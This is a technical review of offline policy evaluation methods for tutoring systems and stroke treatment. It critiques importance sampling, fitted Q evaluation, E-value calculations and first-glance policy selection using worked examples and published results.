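$$\text{average error} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j}|\hat V_j - V_j|, \qquad \text{rank correlation} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{P(P^2-1)}$$

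$$\text{regret@1} = \frac{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{chosen}}}{V_{\text{best}}}$$

Here $d_j$ is the difference between policy $j$'s estimated and true rank, and the rank correlation formula assumes no ties. Dividing the regret by the best value makes it easy to compare across problems, but the result is unstable when the best value is close to zero.

Four policies can be ranked in 24 ways. A method that ranks them at random gets a rank correlation of 0.8 or more with the true order in 4 of the 24, or one time in six. Even a perfect ranking has a two-sided p-value of 0.083, so a two-sided test of rank correlation with four policies can't reach the conventional 5% level. With six policies, a random ranking would be perfect only once in 720 times.

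Regret@1 has a similar weakness. In HOPE's classroom test, the four possible regrets were 0, 0.46, 0.60 and about 0.68. Picking a policy at random gives an average regret of about 0.43, so the importance-sampling methods and FQE, each with a regret of 0.46, did about as well as a random pick.

The live averages are also uncertain. Policies 2 and 3 had average gains about 0.02 apart, and with groups of about 35 students, the standard error of that difference could plausibly be 0.07. With that standard error and a true difference of 0.02, the worse policy would have the higher live average nearly four times in ten. An evaluation method could then be penalized for ranking the two policies correctly.

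The standard errors reported with the scores may not measure how much the results would vary across groups of people. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, they measure variation over three random seeds, or three runs of the same software on the same people. A rank correlation of 0.80 ± 0.09 therefore means that retraining the networks made little difference, but it doesn't show how the result would change with another group of students. In the tables for individual brain-stimulation patients, the standard errors for regret exactly repeat those for average error. One entry is 0.03 ± 0.38, which is impossible for three non-negative values.

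### Whether the tutoring tests are independent

Several methods appear to have worked on real students, but two of the studies almost certainly used the same students, so their results are not independent evidence. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* used logs from 1,148 students and tested its estimates on 140 more. In the 2024 paper, Gao and colleagues divide their students into four subgroups, whose sizes add up to the same totals for the old data and the test semester. Both studies also used 12 problems and four policies.

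The descriptions of what those people received don't match. According to *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, a mixture of policies taught the earlier students over four academic years, and the three learned policies in the test differed in their learning rate. According to the 2024 paper, one random policy taught the earlier students over five semesters, and the three learned policies had the same learning rate. One followed the learned choices at every decision, one only at decisions that seemed critical, and one only at the other decisions. The two accounts can't both be right for the same 140 students. The difference affects the estimates because the importance weights depend on which policy taught the earlier students.

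HOPE's cohort is harder to identify. Gao and colleagues used 1,307 students and ten problems, and don't give the size of the final semester. Much else is the same, including the teaching options, the 14-problem pre-test and the 20-problem post-test. Their test of policy 2 against the expert policy gave a t of 0.612 and a p of 0.543, which implies roughly 45 to 90 students in the two groups together. That is consistent with 140 students split evenly among four policies, which would put 70 in those two groups.

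The cohorts probably overlap, though the papers don't give enough information to be sure. The regrets are evidence against overlap, because several methods in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* had a regret of 0.41 on all three seeds, and 0.41 isn't one of the four values possible in HOPE's test. But a small change in which students are counted could explain this. Moving from 0.46 to 0.41 takes a change of about 0.008 in one group's average gain, which a single student could cause in a group of 35.

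If their data do overlap, the three papers are closer to one classroom test than to three. Suppose the students assigned to the policy with the best results that semester happened to be unusually keen. Every method that favoured this policy would look accurate in all three papers, and researchers who already knew the result might unintentionally keep the design choices that reproduced it. Detecting the error would require data from a new semester.

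The 2024 paper reports random assignment, which protects against deliberate sorting but not against this kind of luck. The 140 are also the students who finished every problem and both exams. If a policy led weaker students to give up, the remaining students' results would make the policy look better than it was.

### How an unbiased estimate can usually pick the worse policy

Importance sampling is right on average, but it can favour the worse of two policies because it often returns 0 in a small log. Suppose the old tutor set an extra exercise for one student in ten, chosen at random, and everyone who does the exercise scores 1. A new policy would set it for everyone, so its value is 1. With one student in the log, importance sampling gives 10 if that student got the exercise and 0 otherwise. This is correct on average, since 0.1 × 10 = 1. But nine times in ten the estimate is 0, and the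 new policy ranks below an alternative known to be worth 0.5.

In *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill call a selection method fair if it is at least as likely to choose the best policy as any other policy. They show that even live testing can be unfair. Suppose one policy always earns 0.3 and another earns 1 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The second has the higher average, but it loses 60% of comparisons in which each policy is tried on one person.

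More data solves the problem in the exercise example. With ten students, the estimate is 0 in only 35% of logs. Over many steps, collecting enough data can be impractical. Doroudi and colleagues give an example with a row of ten positions and 200 steps per trajectory. Going left returns the player to the start and earns 1 point. Going right earns nothing until the last position, where each move right earns 10 points. A policy that goes right 99% of the time is worth about 1,730 points, and one that goes left 99% of the time is worth about 198.

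The log comes from a policy that goes left or right with equal probability, so the importance weights of both candidates have the same distribution. With 1,000 trajectories, importance sampling preferred the worse policy about 60% of the time and weighted importance sampling about 95% of the time. The large rewards come only after a long run of moves to the right, which the log rarely contains. For the same reason, these estimators could rank a tutor that raises quiz marks at once above one that builds up understanding. A fitted model could learn from single steps that moving right leads to the large rewards.

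In another example, half of the people stay for 2 steps and half for 80, and one policy does well with the first group while the other does well with the second. The policies' true values are about 1.4 and 39.6, but their median importance-sampling estimates were 0.98 and 0.01, which ranks them in the wrong order. This happens because a product of 80 ratios is almost always close to zero, so only the short trajectories affect the estimate. Tutoring programs that students can leave at any time produce logs of this kind, and a policy that drives students away produces short trajectories.

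When an evaluator chooses among many policies, the chosen policy's value can instead be overestimated. If each of ten policies has a 10% chance of an estimate ten times too high, and the errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one policy will be overestimated this much. The evaluator will then probably choose such a policy.

Doroudi and colleagues propose a method that can decline to choose a policy, based on guaranteed bounds like those above, but they consider these bounds too conservative to be practical. They also suggest asking which policy would be more likely to win a trial with a given number of people, which a department planning a trial may well want to know. However, the answers can be circular, with A likely to beat B, B likely to beat C, and C likely to beat A.

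### Checking the people who decide the result

The simplest check on a fragile estimate is to remove each person in turn and compute it again. For weighted importance sampling, there is a formula for the change when person $i$ is left out:

$$\hat V_{-i} - \hat V = \frac{w_i\,(\hat V - G_i)}{\sum_{j\ne i} w_j}$$

In the four-student log, where the weighted estimate was 0.741, it gives:

| Student removed | Weight | Score | New estimate |
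|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.56 | 0.9 | 0.619 |
| B | 2.56 | 0.7 | 0.771 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.782 |
| D | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.756 |

A and B have the same weight, but removing A changes the estimate four times as much as removing B, because B's score is close to the average. Checking only the largest weights would miss this difference.

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, extended the idea to fitted Q evaluation (FQE). In FQE, removing one recorded step changes the fitted model and therefore the predictions for other people. They proposed showing the most influential steps to clinicians, who can judge whether the record makes sense. They tried this with simulated patients and intensive-care records.

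A clinician might find that an influential patient's dose was mistyped, or that a patient counted as a survivor had gone to a hospice. The evaluator can then correct the record, and should check less influential patients for the same error. If the record is sound, the patient has to stay in the analysis. Removing patients only because they change the result would bias the estimate, and in a small log the most influential patient may be the only evidence of how the new policy affects similar patients.

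## A worked audit of an apparent improvement in stroke treatment

Most ischaemic strokes happen when a clot blocks blood flow to part of the brain. Doctors then prescribe antithrombotic drugs, which make new clots less likely, but guidelines leave some of the choices open. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) learned a policy for these choices from a Korean stroke registry, found an apparent gain over the doctors, and then looked for explanations other than a better policy. The paper is an August 2026 preprint, and its only author works for the medical AI company JLK. It uses a single registry, which outsiders need approval to access, but it reports enough detail for a reader to check both the gain and the explanation.

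### The records and the decisions

The registry covers 129,033 patients at 20 hospitals. Rhee kept 44,894 who arrived after a guideline change in April 2018 and had a known outcome at three months. About 4,900 others had no recorded outcome, and their strokes were more severe on average (6.8 against 4.0 on the NIHSS, a standard severity score). The results therefore describe a group with somewhat milder strokes than the hospitals treated.

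Doctors make two treatment decisions for each patient, one in the acute phase and one at discharge, with six possible treatments. They gave 58.9% of patients two antiplatelet drugs, but only 2.5% an anticoagulant alone and 1.7% a single antiplatelet drug. The outcome is the modified Rankin Scale (mRS), which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The standard reward is −mRS/6, minus a further 0.3 for death and plus 0.1 for a score of 0 or 1. A smaller reward depends on the change in NIHSS over the first day, but that change is missing for about 80% of patients.

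Of the 421 features that describe a patient, 414 hardly change between the two decisions. Six of the other seven only record the treatment, so this is close to a single-decision problem.

### What the estimators could support

Reweighting failed. The effective sample size was about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the group, and the largest importance weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. Rhee blames the policy, which recommended an anticoagulant alone far more often than doctors did. But the model of the doctors' behaviour was probably also badly wrong. A weight that large over two decisions means the model assigned a probability of about 3 in 100 million at each step to a treatment the doctors actually chose. If the two figures describe the same weights, the average weight is above 10¹¹, when it should be 1.

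That left FQE, and the learning algorithms' own value estimates were 5 to 131 times larger than FQE's across about 450 training runs. Rhee speculates that gains of 0.10 to 0.32 in earlier medical studies might shrink to between 0.001 and 0.003 on the same basis. Rhee's table undercuts this, because it lists those studies as using weighted importance sampling or matching, not the learning algorithms' own estimates.

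Rhee also compared FQE with a weighted doubly robust estimate whose weights were capped at 10. Under the standard reward, the two estimates differed by 0.055, eight times FQE's estimated gain. The paper's tolerance for this check is 0.02, about three times the gain.

### The gain and its disappearance

Rhee then evaluated learned policies under several rewards. One version adds a penalty of 0.2 for early deterioration, meaning that the NIHSS worsens by at least four points within 72 hours. Others subtract a prognosis, which is the outcome that a model built from decision trees predicts from the patient's features without the treatment. The gain is the learned policy's value minus the doctors':

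| Reward | Gain | 95% interval | Published p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 | 0.048 | 0.34 |
| With deterioration penalty | +0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 | 0.0002 | 0.04 |
| Prognosis subtracted from final outcome | +0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 | 0.132 | 0.47 |
| Prognosis subtracted from outcome and penalty | +0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 | 0.291 | 0.6 |
| One-year outcome | +0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
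| One-year outcome, prognosis subtracted | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 | 0.843 | 0.9 |

The one-year rows use the 35,744 patients with a year of follow-up. All the gains are small. Rhee takes one mRS point, or 0.167 on this scale, as the smallest difference that matters to a patient, and the three-month gain of 0.0101 is 6% of that.

The last column corrects a problem with the published p-values. Rhee split the patients into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this with three random seeds. The t-test treats the 15 results as independent, although they reuse the same patients. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, showed that tests of this kind find differences too often when there are none. For $J$ results with sample variance $S^2$, they estimate the variance of the average as

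$$\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)S^2$$

where the ordinary test uses $S^2/J$. With 15 results and test sets a quarter the size of the training sets, the standard error is 2.2 times larger. Rhee cites this correction but replaces $1/J$ with 1 and compares the result with $S^2$, which adds only 12%.

With the full correction, only the gain of 0.0101 still has a p-value below 0.05, and that p-value isn't below 0.0036, the threshold Rhee calculates to account for the 14 rewards tried. The evidence for a gain was therefore already weak before anyone subtracted a prognosis.

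### The E-value

Rhee also reports an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of 0.0101, which seems to make it very robust. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, define the E-value as the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away an association. Suppose the factor multiplies the risk of the outcome by at most $R_1$ and is at most $R_2$ times as common in one treatment group as in the other. It can then change the observed risk ratio by at most a factor of

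$$B = \frac{R_1 R_2}{R_1 + R_2 - 1}$$

Setting $R_1 = R_2 = E$ and $B$ equal to the observed risk ratio $RR$ gives

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}$$

In their example, infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infection as breastfed infants, which gives an E-value of 7.2. The lower end of the confidence interval, 1.8, gives an E-value of 3.0.

For an outcome measured on a scale, VanderWeele and Ding divide the difference in means by the outcome's standard deviation to get $d$, then approximate the risk ratio as $RR \approx e^{0.91d}$. The mRS has a standard deviation of 1.7 in this group, or 0.28 on the reward's scale, so a gain of 0.0101 gives $d = 0.036$, a risk ratio of 1.03 and an E-value of about 1.2. If the whole gain came from the roughly 40% of patients whom the two policies treat differently at the first decision, the E-value would still be only about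 1.4.

Rhee divided by the standard error instead of the standard deviation. The gain is 2.2 standard errors, and $e^{2.245}$ is 9.4, which gives an E-value of 18.37. Rhee calls this conversion non-standard and treats the result as an upper bound. But the conversion makes the E-value a relabelled significance test, which rises as the standard error falls. In the paper's appendix, the same gain has an E-value of 302 if all 15 results count as independent. VanderWeele and Ding point out that a true E-value can't be made arbitrarily large by enlarging the sample.

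In the same paper, Rhee also reports an E-value of 1.36 for an effect of 0.134 in an analysis of antiplatelet treatment. The standard method gives the same E-value if the effect is in mRS points. That effect is more than twice the policy's gain of 0.06 mRS points, yet its E-value is far lower.

Rhee concludes that the E-value didn't reveal the problem because it covers only unrecorded influences on treatment and outcome, while this bias came through the reward. But an E-value calculated in the usual way would have been a clear warning here. An E-value doesn't cover measurement error, selection bias or selective reporting, which VanderWeele and Ding exclude, or an unstable value model.

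*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) recommends reporting the E-value for the confidence limit as well as for the estimate, naming the likely unrecorded factors, and comparing the E-value with the associations of recorded variables. It adds that even a large E-value is little evidence when several confounders are unrecorded.

### What subtracting a prognosis can change

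Rhee attributes the lost gain to "reward-embedded confounding". Sicker patients get more intensive treatment and have worse outcomes, so a reward based on the raw outcome reflects how ill patients were on arrival, and this appears in the evaluation as a benefit of the policy.

This can't be true of the policies' actual values. Let $G$ be a patient's total reward, $x_0$ the patient's features on admission and $g(x_0)$ any prognosis based on them. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the value after subtraction is

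$$V'(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G - g(x_0)] = V(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[g(x_0)]$$

$$V'(\pi_1) - V'(\pi_2) = V(\pi_1) - V(\pi_2)$$

The average of $g(x_0)$ is the same under every policy because it is determined before treatment begins. When all patients have two steps, discounting multiplies this average by the same constant for every policy.

Zhou, Mayer-Hamblett and colleagues (2015), in *Residual Weighted Learning for Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules*, proved the equivalent result for single decisions. They subtract a prognosis for a different reason, to reduce noise. An outcome that is good for most patients may be poor for one who was nearly well on arrival, so the difference from the prognosis is a fairer measure of how the treatment went. In small samples, the subtraction can change which rule a method learns, although the best rule stays the same. *Augmented Outcome-weighted Learning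 for Optimal Treatment Regimes* (2017) also uses these differences to reduce noise.

The earlier hospital example, where clinicians treated 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones, shows when the subtraction does nothing and when it matters. The prognosis here is the average survival in the log for each severity, 0.58 for severe patients and 0.905 for mild ones:

| | Survival with drug | Survival without | After subtraction, with drug | After subtraction, without |
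|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| Mild | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.045 | −0.005 |

If the evaluation uses each patient's severity, the drug's benefit is 0.20 for severe patients and 0.05 for mild ones in both halves of the table, so the average stays at 0.125. If only the prognosis uses severity, the estimated benefit changes from −0.215 to +0.045. The subtraction then removes much of the confounding, but also part of the real benefit.

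Rhee's explanation could therefore work if the prognosis model had important information that the value model lacked. The prognosis model did use more features, 743 against 421, but according to the paper, most of the features left out of the value model hardly varied, were missing for over 95% of patients, or were administrative.

Other features were discharge scores, length of stay and discharge destination. The paper describes the full feature set as available at admission, but these can't be. It lists no step that removes them from the prognosis model. If they stayed in, the prognosis isn't a function of $x_0$ and the proof above doesn't apply. A drug that helped patients recover before discharge would also improve their predicted outcome, and the subtraction would cancel some of its measured benefit.

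### Where the drop could have come from

The paper leaves several explanations open, and more than one may be right.

Rhee appears to have trained a new policy for each reward. The effective sample size was 0.21% under the standard reward and 2.5% after the prognosis was subtracted. Effective sample size depends only on the probabilities of actions, so the policies must differ. The gains of +0.0069 and +0.0033 therefore belong to different policies, and the drop between them can't show that the first gain was false.

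The version with the prognosis subtracted also has a different goal, because it drops the extra deduction for death and the bonus for a good recovery. This can change the true difference between two policies, but it can't explain the one-year result, because the two rewards used there, as described, differ only in the prediction that Rhee subtracted.

**The deterioration penalty.** Adding the penalty changes the goal, so the rise from +0.0069 to +0.0101 needs no confounding to explain it. Subtracting the predicted chance of deterioration, on the other hand, should change nothing for a fixed policy. Rhee combined both versions of the penalty with both versions of the final outcome:

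| | Raw penalty | Prediction subtracted from penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Raw final outcome | +0.0101 | about +0.006 |
| Prognosis subtracted from final outcome | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

The upper right figure follows from the average effects Rhee reports. Moving from left to right lowers the gain by about 0.004 in the first row and raises it by 0.009 in the second. These changes are about as large as the gain under study, and if the prediction uses only admission data, they come from retraining and estimation error. Rhee's headline figure, which attributes 218.6% of the fall to confounding of the final outcome, comes from the same source. Subtracting the prognosis from the outcome lowered the gain by 0.0167, and the adjusted penalty then raised it by 0.0090.

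The clearest evidence of errors in the value model comes from Rhee's separate analysis of statins, which lower cholesterol. It fits one model of the outcome to the 40,571 patients who received a statin and another to the 4,403 who did not, and compares the predictions. Subtracting the prognosis changes neither treatment rule, so it shouldn't affect the result, yet the estimated benefit fell from 0.0355 to 0.0088. The analysis used almost the same features as the prognosis model, so missing information about severity can't explain the fall either. The models probably fit the effect of severity poorly, especially for the small untreated group, and removing the prognosis reduced the resulting error. Another appendix reports an unadjusted benefit for the same patients of only 0.006 mRS points, or 0.001 on the reward's scale, which also suggests that these estimates are unreliable.

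If FQE had the same problem, Rhee would be right that severity produced the apparent gain. But the error would come from the value model, and a better model of the raw outcome would also remove it.

A simple test would distinguish between these explanations. The evaluator would freeze one policy, run FQE with the raw outcome and again after subtracting a prognosis based only on admission data, and compare the two estimated gains. Any difference is estimation error. The paper doesn't report this test. Its main conclusion, that the registry gives no good evidence of an improvement over the doctors, holds whichever explanation is right.

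### The six checks, applied to tutoring logs

Rhee turned the audit into a checklist and applied it to three widely cited medical studies. None had reported FQE, the checklist's first item. The checklist comes from this one registry, and Rhee acknowledges that nobody has validated it elsewhere.

| Check | Threshold or result in the stroke study | Use with tutoring logs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the learner's values with FQE | Don't rely on the learner's values if they are at least twice FQE's | Yes |
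| 2. Effective sample size | At least 10% of the sample; the study had 0.21% | Yes, but as a number of students |
| 3. E-value | 18.37 passed, 4.70 was marginal | Only if people influenced the actions |
| 4. Subtract prognosis from rewards | Prognosis explained 70% of the variance, with no treatment among its 20 main predictors | Yes, to reduce noise |
| 5. Compare with other methods | Statin and recurrence analyses | Yes, if their errors differ |
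| 6. Stability across subgroups | Severity pattern tentative, hospital pattern vanished | Only to suggest new tests |

The 10% threshold is too lenient for small logs and can be too strict for very large ones. Ten per cent of a class of 100 is only ten students, which is too few to support a conclusion, while 1% of a million practice sessions may be plenty. For the probability tutor, a policy that gives its preferred option probability 0.5 passes with 31%, and one that gives it 0.6 fails with 6%.

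An evaluator needs the E-value only where students or teachers influenced the actions, and should calculate it from the size of the effect.

Subtracting a prognosis may be more useful in tutoring than in the stroke registry. A pre-test is taken before tutoring starts, and much of the variation in post-test scores comes from what students already knew. If a prediction from the pre-test explains half the variance, subtracting it reduces the standard deviation of scores by about 30%. The prediction must not use hints, times or errors from the session, because the tutor's choices affect them.

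The normalised learning gain already subtracts the pre-test score, but it then divides by the room for improvement, or its square root. Unlike the subtraction, the division gives more weight to students who started with high marks, so the policy with the highest average gain may not have the highest average post-test score.

For the fifth check, Rhee counts FQE, the statin analysis and an analysis of repeat strokes as independent, but all three use patients from the same registry, and the first two use the same prognosis model. The repeat-stroke analysis is the most useful addition, because preventing repeat strokes is the main purpose of these drugs. It found no significant reduction in repeat ischaemic strokes for any treatment comparison (p between 0.12 and 0.23). In a tutor that makes random choices, a comparable check would compare students who happened to receive the recommended option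 with those who didn't, one decision at a time. This needs no value model, but it can't measure the combined effect of all ten decisions.

In the subgroup check, the estimated statin effect was 4.6 times larger in severe strokes than in mild ones. Rhee proposes this only as a hypothesis for a trial, and the pattern was absent when the outcome was a repeat stroke. The policy's estimated gain was also larger at hospitals whose doctors agreed with it less, but subtracting the prognosis removed this pattern. Tutoring logs are usually much smaller, so a similar gap in effect between strong and weak students could easily come from a handful of people.

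## Choosing a policy for each person and trying it in practice

An average over everyone in the log can hide that different people do best under different policies. Suppose 80% of students gain 0.10 under policy A and 0.06 under policy B, while the other 20% lose 0.10 under A and gain 0.20 under B. The average gain is 0.06 if everyone gets A and 0.088 if everyone gets B, but 0.12 if each student gets the better of the two. Achieving that extra gain requires choosing a policy when the student arrives, using only the first recorded observations.

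### How first-glance selection works

In 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed first-glance off-policy selection (FPS) for this problem. Given a log and a fixed set of candidate policies, it produces a rule that assigns one of those policies to each newcomer.

FPS first sorts the students in the log into groups by their initial state. In the probability course, Gao and colleagues left out 25 of the 142 attributes, such as problem difficulty, because they were the same for every student on a given problem. They grouped students on the other 117 with a clustering algorithm that describes each group by how the attributes vary together and puts each student in the group whose pattern fits best. They settled on four groups using a standard score of how well the groups separate.

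Ideally, the groups would be the ones in which a separate choice of policy pays off most. Gao and colleagues write this goal as finding the grouping $k$ that maximises

$$\sum_i\left[\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{k(i)} - V^{\beta}_{k(i)}\right]$$

where $k(i)$ is student $i$'s group and $V^{\pi}_{k(i)}$ is that group's average outcome under policy $\pi$. The clustering doesn't use outcomes, so it can't aim at this goal directly, and two groups with very different habits may do best under the same policy. But searching for the grouping with the highest estimated total would be risky in a small log, because every extra split adds another chance of a lucky estimate.

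Next, FPS adds synthetic students to each group. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses records into a few hidden numbers and generates new records from them, learns how the group's students move from one problem to the next. It then generates trajectories in which the old policy picks the actions. These can fill gaps between similar students, but all the information in them comes from the real students. In the smallest group, the network had only 24 students from which to learn how twelve teaching decisions lead to a learning gain.

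For each group $m$ with $n_m$ students, FPS then estimates how much each candidate would gain over the old policy:

$$\hat D_m^{\pi} = \frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{i\in m}\left(w_i G_i - G_i\right)$$

The first term is the importance-sampling estimate of the candidate's value, and the second is the group's recorded average. The candidate with the highest estimate becomes the group's policy. A new student joins the group whose members' initial states are, on average, closest to the student's own, and gets that group's policy.

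These estimates are noisy in small groups. If a candidate policy gives its preferred option probability 0.5, then over 12 problems the groups of 345, 678, 101 and 24 students have effective sample sizes of about 84, 165, 25 and 6. By the variance bound in the same paper, the standard deviation of the estimated gain in the smallest group could be as large as 0.36 times the largest possible outcome. Doroudi and colleagues warn that importance sampling can favour the worse of two policies more often than not, and this warning is especially relevant here.

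If a candidate always picks the same option in a given situation, a student matches all 12 of its choices with probability 1 in 531,441, so in a real group every weight would almost certainly be zero. The estimated gain is then minus the group's recorded average, which is positive for any group whose students did badly. The candidate would appear to beat the old policy there only because nobody in the group had tried it. Anyone who uses this estimator should check the weights in each group before trusting the ranking.

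### The classroom test of FPS

The test used 1,288 students, some of whom were probably also in HOPE's cohort. The logged data came from the first 1,148. The other 140 finished the course in the sixth semester, when the candidate policies were three learned policies and the instructors' own. Gao and colleagues report that FPS improved learning gains by 208% over the instructors' policy and by 136% over the policies that existing evaluation methods selected.

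The tutor assigned each of these students one of the four policies at random, for reasons of fairness. The appendix explains this, but the main text describes FPS as deploying policies to students as they arrive. The researchers recorded which policy FPS would have chosen for each student, and afterwards averaged the results of the students who happened to have received their FPS choice.

Matching students afterwards is a sound method. It is off-policy evaluation with a single decision, where every policy had a known probability of 1/4. If $s(x_i)$ is the policy that a selection rule picks for a student with initial state $x_i$, and $A_i$ is the policy the student received, the rule's value is approximately

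$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} 4\cdot\mathbb{1}\{A_i = s(x_i)\}\,G_i$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. One random semester can therefore test any number of selection rules, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The price is that only about 35 of the 140 students count for any one rule. The researchers also compared 18 versions of existing methods, FPS and two reduced versions of FPS on the same students, so a lucky group of students could favour one method over many others.

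The group results are below. The printed gains are far above 1, the highest possible gain, so they are probably in hundredths.

| Group | Students in the log | Students in the test semester | Average gain in the log (printed 95% interval) | Average gain under FPS's choice (printed 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 345 | 30 | 1.9 (1.7 to 2.1) | 17.7 (−1.7 to 37.1) |
| 2 | 678 | 92 | 0.7 (0.6 to 0.8) | 13.6 (−5.2 to 32.4) |
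| 3 | 101 | 12 | −0.5 (1.7 to 2.1) | 24.0 (10.2 to 37.7) |
| 4 | 24 | 6 | −1.5 (−0.3 to 1.2) | 31.7 (10.1 to 53.3) |

Two of the intervals for the log exclude their own averages. The interval for group 3 is the same as the one for group 1, probably because of a copying error. The paper also mentions a group of 45 students, which matches none of the four groups.

FPS did no better than the best existing methods in groups 1 and 2, so its whole advantage comes from groups 3 and 4. Students in group 3 rushed from question to question, and those in group 4 overused hints and still made many mistakes. Under the policy that the existing methods favoured, their average gains were −11.7 and −19.9 respectively. The groups had only 12 and 6 students in the test semester. According to a companion paper, *Get a Head Start* (Gao, Yang and Chi, 2024), four students in group 3 received FPS's choice and four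 received the other policy. In group 4, two received FPS's choice and three received the other.

The interval for group 4 is far too narrow for two students. It is the average plus or minus 1.96 times a spread of 11, but with two observations the multiplier should be 12.7, which gives an interval from about −108 to 171. The companion paper labels the 11 as a standard deviation, and if that is right, the interval still extends 99 points on each side of the average. Group 3's gain stays above zero with 3.18, the correct multiplier for four students. Group 3 is the only group whose average under FPS's choice is clearly positive.

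The headline percentages also don't match the printed averages. Weighted by group size, the averages are 16.1 for FPS and 10.9 for the existing methods, an advantage of 48% rather than 136%. The FPS average is about 18 times the log's overall average of 0.9, so the 208% must use another baseline, most likely the instructors' policy in the test semester. HOPE's classroom test measured 0.054 for that policy, or 5.4 in these units, which would make the improvement about 200%. The instructors' policy thus seems to have produced much larger gains in the last semester than before, so any comparison with earlier semesters overstates the advantage of FPS.

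A direct test of the two policies would need few students. Students in groups 1 and 2 would get the same policy either way, so the test needs only the others. If individual gains have a standard deviation of about 0.35, as HOPE's figures imply, detecting a difference as large as the one reported for group 3 takes about 15 students per policy. Groups 3 and 4 supply 18 students a semester, so two semesters would be enough if those students were split between the two policies.

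Gao and colleagues also tested the grouping step alone, without synthetic trajectories, in the simulated sepsis ward. They gave some patients an unrecorded illness that made antibiotics less effective. With 5,000 logged patients, regret was 0.020 for FPS and 0.050 for the best of six existing methods. With 10,000, it was 0.016 for FPS and 0.019 for the best existing method. Grouping by first observations helped when data were moderately scarce, but nearly all of the advantage disappeared with the larger log.

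### EduPlanner and waiting for more behaviour

The companion paper calls its method EduPlanner. It uses the same four groups, estimator and semester of 140 students as FPS, so it is an earlier account of the same test, not a second success. FPS adds the variance bound and the sepsis simulation. For the single-policy version used as a comparison, FPS picks the candidate that wins in the most groups, while EduPlanner picks the one with the highest average estimate across groups.

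EduPlanner's published comparisons show more clearly what each part of the method contributes. Gao and colleagues report that the gap between the estimated and actual result of the chosen policy was 3 for the full method, 6 without the synthetic students and 10 when the clustering used all 142 attributes. Fitted Q-evaluation with synthetic data, an existing method, also had a gap of 3 but chose a worse policy, so a small estimation error does not guarantee a good choice.

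The first observations of a student may give little indication of how that student will work. *Behavior-Aware Off-Policy Selection in High-Stake Human-Centric Environments* (2025) presents HBO, which infers hidden characteristics from a person's behaviour and estimates when to intervene, whereas FPS chooses a policy when the person arrives. The paper reports significantly better course outcomes in tutoring and better survival in sepsis treatment.

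Waiting to choose a policy can reduce the benefit, because the student works the early problems under a default policy. Suppose a learned policy gains 0.01 per problem for the students it helps and loses 0.01 per problem for the others, and an immediate choice is right 60% of the time. Over 12 problems, choosing immediately gains 12 × (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.01 = 0.024 on average. If observing the student for three problems raises the accuracy to 80%, choosing then gains 9 × (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.01 = 0.054. If it raises the accuracy to only 62%, waiting gains about 0.022, slightly less than choosing immediately.

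Gao and colleagues' appendix on FPS has some evidence on how much the early problems reveal. They grouped the logged students by their first 1 to 11 problems instead of their initial state, and repeated the selection with five existing methods. The value estimates generally became more accurate as the grouping used more problems, but the methods still picked a worse policy in 50 of the 55 cases.

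### What happened when policies met students

The clearest success for a policy chosen offline comes from the fractions game Refraction. Mandel and colleagues wanted fewer players to quit early. The game teaches seven concepts, and the policy sets the order in which a player receives six of them. Players earned one point for each concept they completed after the first, and had to pass a final test level to earn the last point.

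They fitted a model of the players, derived a policy from it, and scored the policy by per-decision importance sampling on a period of the log that the model had not used. If the scores were disappointing, they designed a new way of summarising the player and repeated the process. Constraints on the order left 560 fixed sequences, so the 11,300 logged players gave about 20 per sequence on average, before accounting for players who quit. Estimating the points for early concepts required a match on only the first few choices, and many more players matched those.

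Mandel and colleagues used the score to catch an error that ordinary model checking would have missed. Each model assumed that a player was in one of several hidden states. As the researchers raised the number of states from 5 to 20, predictions for unseen players kept improving, but the estimated value of the resulting policy peaked at 10 states and then fell sharply. The extra states captured details of play that didn't matter for choosing the next concept.

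In the live test with 2,000 players, the learned policy beat the random and designers' orders by 32%, or 0.38 concepts, which is about one level (p = 0.002 against random). The best fixed sequence was not significantly better than random (p = 0.11), and the designers' order did slightly worse than random. The learned policy ended up close to selection at arrival, because it chose between two fixed sequences based on how a player did in the introduction. It apparently sent strong players to a mathematical concept and weaker ones to spatial reasoning.

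Mandel and colleagues chose the version of the policy with the largest advantage in its own held-out period. Choosing this way tends to inflate the offline score, but not the live result.

The largest case is the tutoring system of the CK-12 Foundation, a non-profit publisher of free lessons. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* describes how the system chose among hints, definitions, lesson paragraphs and other help after a wrong answer. It picked the help at random in the biology course from August 2022 to January 2023, and then in five other science courses. The log has more than 23.8 million requests for help. Because each decision stands alone, the offline estimate for a piece of help is the average result of the students who received it.

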